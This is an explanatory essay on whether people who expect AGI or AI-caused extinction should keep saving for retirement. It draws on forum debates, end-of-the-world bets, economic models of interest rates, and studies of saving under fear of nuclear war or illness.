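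A LessWrong writer who expects AGI within a decade doubted that most readers had time to save enough to live on for life if their labour became worthless. A person who saves $20,000 a year for ten years, at a real return of 5%, has about $252,000, which covers a little over four years of spending at $60,000 a year. The writer still recommended an emergency fund. A commenter answered that the money would go further as AI made goods cheaper, though land and rent would probably stay expensive. The commenter thought savings were especially important in countries outside the United States with no large AI companies to tax, where any basic income would probably be lower.

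### Buying AI shares

Savers can also choose investments that should do well if AI takes their jobs. A computer science student on the Effective Altruism Forum planned to buy shares in AI companies as soon as they had any money to save, and expected thousandfold returns during the singularity. At that return, a company worth $1 trillion today would be worth about eight times what the whole world now produces in a year. That is possible in an economy that AI has made hundreds of times larger, but a modest basic income might already pay for a comfortable life there.

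The hedge would make sense even with much smaller returns, because the shares would gain value in the same future in which the student's skills became less valuable. But if AI progress stalls, AI shares could crash, and the student is most likely to need an ordinary pension in that case. One person who replied recommended some diversification. Kaufman also thought that markets were underestimating AI, but he hadn't acted on it because he found it hard to work out which companies would win.

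Mowshowitz objects to such investments on moral grounds. He argues that buying into AI companies by default gives them more funding and more ambition, which speeds up a technology that may kill everyone. In 2023 he made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, because they had so much cash that their share prices hardly affected what they could spend. The exception holds only as long as a company can pay for its AI projects without raising money from investors. Buying listed shares also does less harm than putting money directly into a start-up, because the buyer pays another shareholder and helps the company only by pushing up the share price very slightly.

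### Wealth as influence after AGI

Some people want to own assets when transformative AI arrives because they expect wealth to bring power afterwards. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that talent is hard to buy today because talented people are rare, rich people often can't identify them, and many of them care more about their work than about money. Its example is Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but fell far behind. The essay argues that once AI systems do the work better than people, anyone who can pay for the computing power can have as many copies of the best researcher as they like. Money then buys results more easily, and people without it can no longer rise through talent.

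According to the essay, governments could still keep everyone comfortable, but those who own capital when AI replaces labour might keep their advantage permanently. The essay is mostly about people and states with large fortunes, though, and someone with a 401(k) wouldn't necessarily share that advantage.

Two LessWrong users argued about this in 2026. One thought that $1,000 saved now might be worth $1 trillion by 2050 and buy fractions of galaxies, in which case hardly anything a person could buy today would be worth giving that up. The other replied that rich people would have to be powerful enough to shut billions of others out of the future permanently, but not powerful enough to take anything from small shareholders. The second user also doubted that it would ever matter whether someone had $100,000 or $107,500 invested, and noted that the extra $7,500 would pay for a family trip to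 Italy. The reply is convincing about small savers, but it leaves open what a person with $50 million should do. Denkenberger adds that for an altruist, reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than owning galaxies.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a race for this kind of wealth. When transformative AI arrives in the model, it takes over human work, and each household receives a share of the AI labour. A number called λ (lambda) sets how much that share depends on the household's wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, and if λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more. Economic growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when the AI arrives, and households know the odds of it arriving in any given year.

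Maresca took those odds from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting website Metaculus. With λ at 1, the interest rate on a one-year loan is 9.85% using Cotra's forecasts and 16.34% using Metaculus's. With λ at 0, it is about 3% using either. The race raises interest rates because only capital that a household owns counts towards its share of AI labour, so households want extra compensation for lending money instead of buying capital.

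Households in the model initially save around 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca accepts is extreme. Because they all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, nobody gets ahead. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. A commenter objected that the savings would pay for data centres and so bring the benefits of AI sooner. The model leaves out this effect because it treats AI's arrival date as fixed. Maresca called the criticism reasonable and said the paper was mainly about interest rates and made no strong claims about welfare.

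For an individual saver, the most useful result is that the response to AI forecasts depends heavily on λ. With λ at 0, households respond to the prospect of AI by saving less, and for the first five to 12 years they consume more than the economy produces. With λ at 1, the same forecasts make them save most of their income. The model doesn't establish which value is right, because that depends on who will own AI systems and what governments will do about it. It also leaves out extinction. A summary that Maresca co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that readers might cut their spending and build up investments before short timelines become widely accepted. The people most likely to have stopped saving are those who are especially pessimistic about AI and those who expect it to bring overwhelming abundance almost at once, and the summary adds that its suggestion may not apply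 to either group.

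## Does ordinary saving show that believers doubt their forecasts?

The psychologist Paul Bloom once heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct in about ten years. The professor was very funny about it. When Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, the professor avoided the questions. Bloom acknowledged that it was none of his business, but guessed that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived and that he didn't want to admit it.

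Many critics suspect that believers doubt their forecasts, and there is a serious argument for this view. People who expect AI to kill them soon would be better off if they saved less, borrowed more or bet on their forecast. As far as anyone can tell, most do none of these things. Because financial mistakes cost more than talk, what people do with their money is better evidence of what they think, and it suggests that they don't fully believe the forecast. They needn't be lying, since people can be wrong about what they believe.

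The story is weaker evidence than the argument, because Bloom never found out what the professor did with his money. The professor might have been just as unwilling to discuss it if he had emptied his pension.

### Why don't they borrow?

The economist Bryan Caplan has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), he writes that people who took such a pessimistic view seriously "obviously would" do so. One answer in the 2022 LessWrong thread mentioned taking out loans, but Caplan is probably right that few people borrow on a large scale for this reason.

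Whether they should depends on the interest rate. Suppose a borrower owes nothing until a single payment at the end of the loan. Call the amount they must then repay for each dollar borrowed *R*, after inflation, and call the chance that they will be dead by then, or that money will have stopped mattering, *p*. If they otherwise expect to be about as well off then as now, borrowing a first dollar is worthwhile when

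(1 − *p*) × *R* < 1.

If *p* is 99%, *R* can be anything up to 100. For a loan due in ten years, that means an interest rate of up to about 58% a year above inflation, so the professor should have found almost any such loan attractive. If *p* is 50%, *R* must be less than 2, which means a rate below about 7%, and many unsecured loans cost more. Lenders also usually want monthly payments from the start, so the borrower repays much of the money before the date they are worried about.

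Mowshowitz advises worried readers against taking on debt, except for a mortgage. He asks what someone with a loan due in 2033 will do if the world hasn't ended by then. Anyone who intends to repay has to start setting money aside now, which leaves little extra to spend.

This answer works for people who want to be able to repay in every future where they are alive. It works less well for the professor, who could reasonably accept being bankrupt in a future he thought had a 1% chance. Mowshowitz concedes that he would give different advice to someone who was confident enough and had a good use for the money, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident. He also points out that people need far less certainty to campaign about a danger than to stake their finances on its date.

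### Bets on the end of the world

A pessimist who bets on the end of the world can't collect the winnings afterwards, so Caplan lends the pessimist money and gets back a larger sum if the world survives. He made the first such bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares now runs. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on 1 January 2030.

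Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has made two similar bets. The first was with Vasco Grilo, who wanted to be able to give more to animal welfare.

| Borrower and lender | Paid at the start | Owed if people survive, plus inflation | Interest a year above inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky from Caplan, 2017 | $100 | $200 on 1 January 2030 | 5.5% |
| Colbourn from Grilo, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 at the end of 2027 | 21% |
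| Colbourn from Caplan, 2026 | $250 | $500 on 1 January 2030 | at least 19% |

None of the three has come due yet. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. He sent the €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group, at Colbourn's request. Colbourn or his heirs must repay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, if any of them is alive at the end of 2027.

In all three bets *R* is 2, so by the formula above they make sense only for someone who puts *p* above 50%. Colbourn thought he had about a 50% chance of not having to repay Grilo, which makes that bet roughly break-even. But he had other reasons to accept it. He thought €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much in 2028, and he wanted to show publicly that he was serious. He also expected his start-up and cryptocurrency investments to more than double by the end of 2027 if everyone survived. An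 investor that optimistic should accept the loan even with a p(doom) of zero, so the bet is weaker evidence of his p(doom) than it looks.

Refusing such a bet is also weak evidence of doubt. A bank loan wouldn't have to be repaid after the end of the world either, so a pessimist who wants money now should take whichever loan is cheaper, whatever their p(doom). One commenter told Colbourn that he could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and repaid about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, but that rate might rise.

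Caplan says that before Colbourn, only Yudkowsky had tried to make this bet with him. But several people on the Effective Altruism Forum offered to bet against Colbourn, one for a six-figure sum, and he was willing to bet up to $250,000. It was hard to guarantee that he would pay. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract secured on his house would probably be unenforceable. Sincere pessimists are also bad credit risks, because they plan to spend the money and may have little left if they are wrong. Large bets would therefore probably be rare even if many people believed in doom.

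### What low interest rates imply for a household

Caplan describes his bet with Yudkowsky as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could have doubled his $100 without betting. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. If people expect AI to make them rich, they want to borrow against their future wealth, and if they expect it to kill them, they see little point in lending. Both expectations should raise real interest rates. In their paper, a standard growth model using Cotra's probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive gives much higher rates than the market did at the time. They conclude that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of under ten years.

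This is evidence about what investors as a group expect. It might reasonably make a believer less confident, but it isn't evidence that the believer is insincere. Someone who still thinks the market is wrong has a reason to borrow cheaply before rates rise, but most households can't borrow at anything like the rate a government pays. The closest they can usually get is a long fixed-rate mortgage, which is also the one kind of debt Mowshowitz recommends.

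### Cowen's challenge to buy insurance

Tyler Cowen, another economist, thinks people worried about AI should buy put options. A put is the right to sell an investment at a set price until a set date, so it gains value when the market crashes. If the set price is far below the current price, the put is cheap but will probably expire worthless. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on such puts. He expects most AI disasters to include a period of alarm in which people who own puts could sell them at a profit. Few worried people buy them, and he suspects this is because, deep down, they know AI "really won't be that bad after all".

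Caplan expects believers to borrow and spend, while Cowen expects them to use part of their savings to insure against a crash they will live through. A person with a full 401(k) and a few put options would pass Cowen's test but not Caplan's.

Cowen was responding to the science writer Tom Chivers, who thinks that AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) reports that people worried about AI have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in Nvidia. Cowen doesn't count such investments as evidence of a high p(doom), because their owners can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return. He is right that they are poor evidence, since an AI optimist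 would buy the same shares. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that the two views look so alike to an investor.

Other critics of the idea expect the end to come without warning. Cowen had already answered them in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), where he asks why anyone is so sure now if 20 years of further evidence won't persuade a single extra investor. That is a fair question, but puts pay out only if share prices fall, and prices might not fall even if investors became worried. AI companies could be making record profits at the time, and investors would gain little by swapping their shares for cash unless they meant to spend it before an extinction made both worthless.

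Uncertain timing is also a bigger problem than Cowen allows. *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) replies that nobody needs an option that lasts ten years, presumably because they can buy new ones as the old ones expire, but they would have to pay for each new one. Suppose, for illustration, that someone sees a 50% chance of extinction within ten years, and thinks that in a fifth of those futures the market will crash early enough for them to enjoy the winnings. That is a 10% chance over ten years, or about 1% a year. A one-year put would have to pay about 100 times its price to break even on that risk alone. It could also pay out in crashes with other causes, but sellers already charge for those. A fund that one forum writer looked at, which gains when investors expect turbulence, had lost 90% of its value in about five years.

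### Do people who fear catastrophe save less?

*The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) reports an unusually direct test on followers of Harold Camping, a Christian radio host who predicted that the world as people knew it would end on 21 May 2011. The followers were offered $5 before that date or a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. Nearly all preferred the $5 to any amount on offer. Seventh-day Adventists, who expect Christ to return but don't claim to know when, chose much as people do in ordinary laboratory studies. The choices were private, so Camping's followers weren't trying to impress anyone.

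Leaving impatience aside, it makes sense to choose $5 now over $500 later only if the chance of being able to use the later money is below 1%. The experiment therefore shows that people's choices can reveal a near-certain belief tied to a specific date. Someone who put the chance of doom by that date at 50% would have chosen any later payment over $10.

Nuclear war is a closer comparison, because people who feared it were uncertain whether and when it would come. The economist Joel Slemrod proposed that this fear shortened people's horizons and so made them less willing to save. He tested the idea in the postwar United States in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), then in nineteen rich countries in 1981–84. The second study, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), found that where 10% more of the population thought a world war likely, the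 net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower.

That effect seems too big. If only the extra 10% of people saved less, and they had average incomes, each would have to cut their saving by 41% of their income to produce it. Either fear of war also affected people who told the survey that war was unlikely, or the countries differed in some other way that the study didn't capture, which is plausible with only nineteen countries.

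A later study, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992), compared individuals using American telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be running their savings down, even after the researchers allowed for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. The paper also cites a Gallup poll from the end of 1983, in which 52% of Americans gave a world war within ten years at least an even chance. Some may have said 50% because they had no idea how likely it was. But millions of the 52% must have kept saving, and it would be odd to conclude that none of them meant their answer.

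Economists have also studied how people use their money after learning that they may die soon. Kværner (2016) linked cancer diagnoses in Norway to records of wealth and family. After a diagnosis, single people tended to spend more and couples to save more, apparently to leave money to the surviving partner. In Sweden, Fernstrom found that people who were young, rich and otherwise healthy ran down their savings when their chances of survival fell, while parents and people who were old, poor or already unhealthy didn't. Single people in Sweden increased their savings by more than couples did, the opposite of the Norwegian pattern. In the year they start chemotherapy and the year after, people in Australia withdraw more of their retirement savings early, especially if they have lost income or their illness is terminal.

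Wanting to provide for a family explains why some cancer patients keep saving, but it doesn't explain why someone who expects human extinction would save, since no heirs would survive. On the whole, this research gives the critics some support, because people who fear for the future tend to save less. But the tendency is uneven, and many people with good reason to expect an early death barely change what they do.

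### Why a sincere believer might save anyway

The simplest explanation is uncertainty, since most people who worry about AI also think they may still need money. Another is that many of them would gain little by changing their plans. By lexande's method, switching to the best spending plan is worth as much as a 5% raise to someone who sees a 50% chance of the world ending in ten years. At 99%, it is worth as much as a fourfold increase in spending, although nobody could get the full benefit without borrowing decades of future pay. This explanation doesn't help the professor much.

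Social pressure may matter more than either. One LessWrong essayist argues that people can't really bet on doom, partly because society gives them a clear plan for an ordinary future (a degree, a job, a house, a pension) and none for a catastrophe. Saving as usual requires no research and no explanation to one's family. People who make eccentric financial choices can also lose others' trust, which is a particular problem for anyone trying to persuade a funder or a politician to take AI seriously. If people save to meet the expectations of colleagues and relatives, their pensions are only weak evidence of what they believe.

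Some people who believe the forecast never apply it to their own lives. Mowshowitz, who shares their worries, says many of them keep the information separate from the rest of their thinking and live as if the risk didn't exist. He thinks this has drawbacks but also protects them from despair and from ruining their finances. This explanation comes closest to what the critics claim. Such a person would sincerely defend the forecast in an argument but ignore it when choosing a pension. Whether that counts as believing it depends partly on how belief is defined.

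### How much a pension can reveal

Suppose a 30-year-old sees a 50% chance of extinction within ten years and expects an ordinary future otherwise. A dollar saved now that would grow to $5.50 by age 65 still has an expected value of $2.75. If the chance of extinction is 99%, the expected value is less than six cents. Most people who put the risk at 50% therefore have a good reason to save, but those who put it at 99% have hardly any.

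The next table uses invented numbers to show what a critic could learn from seeing someone save as usual. Suppose the critic starts out 80% sure that the person is sincere about their forecast. Suppose also that 95% of insincere people save as usual, whatever they say about AI. Among sincere people, 80% of those who see a 50% chance of transformative AI soon save as usual, but only 20% of those who see a 99% chance do.

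| Stated chance of extinction | Chance of sincerity if they save as usual | Chance of sincerity if they have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 94% |
| 99% | 46% | 98% |

At 50%, an insincere person is only 1.2 times as likely as a sincere one to save in the ordinary way, so the critic's opinion hardly changes. At 99%, an insincere person is nearly five times as likely to do so, and the critic should now think the person is probably insincere. Different assumptions would give different figures, and if social pressure makes nearly everyone save, even the 99% result becomes much weaker.

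If saving counts against a person's sincerity, stopping has to count in its favour. But people who stop saving are instead criticised for losing their judgement or, as in *Are you really in a race?*, for being carried away by their group. The LessWrong essayist imagines a sceptic asking a doomer about retirement savings. The doomer proudly explains that they spent the money on a farewell tour, a bunker and a factory for turning petroleum into glucose, and the sceptic backs away. Either criticism could be right about a particular person, but anyone who accepts both can dismiss a forecaster whether or not that person saves.

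Cowen goes further and takes the behavior of people who worry about AI as a hint that AI won't be so bad. But a forecaster's savings are evidence about the danger only if the forecaster knows something that the public arguments leave out. Mowshowitz warns against ignoring a risk because nobody will bet their life on it. Someone who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe has good reason to keep paying into a pension, even though a risk that large would be an emergency.
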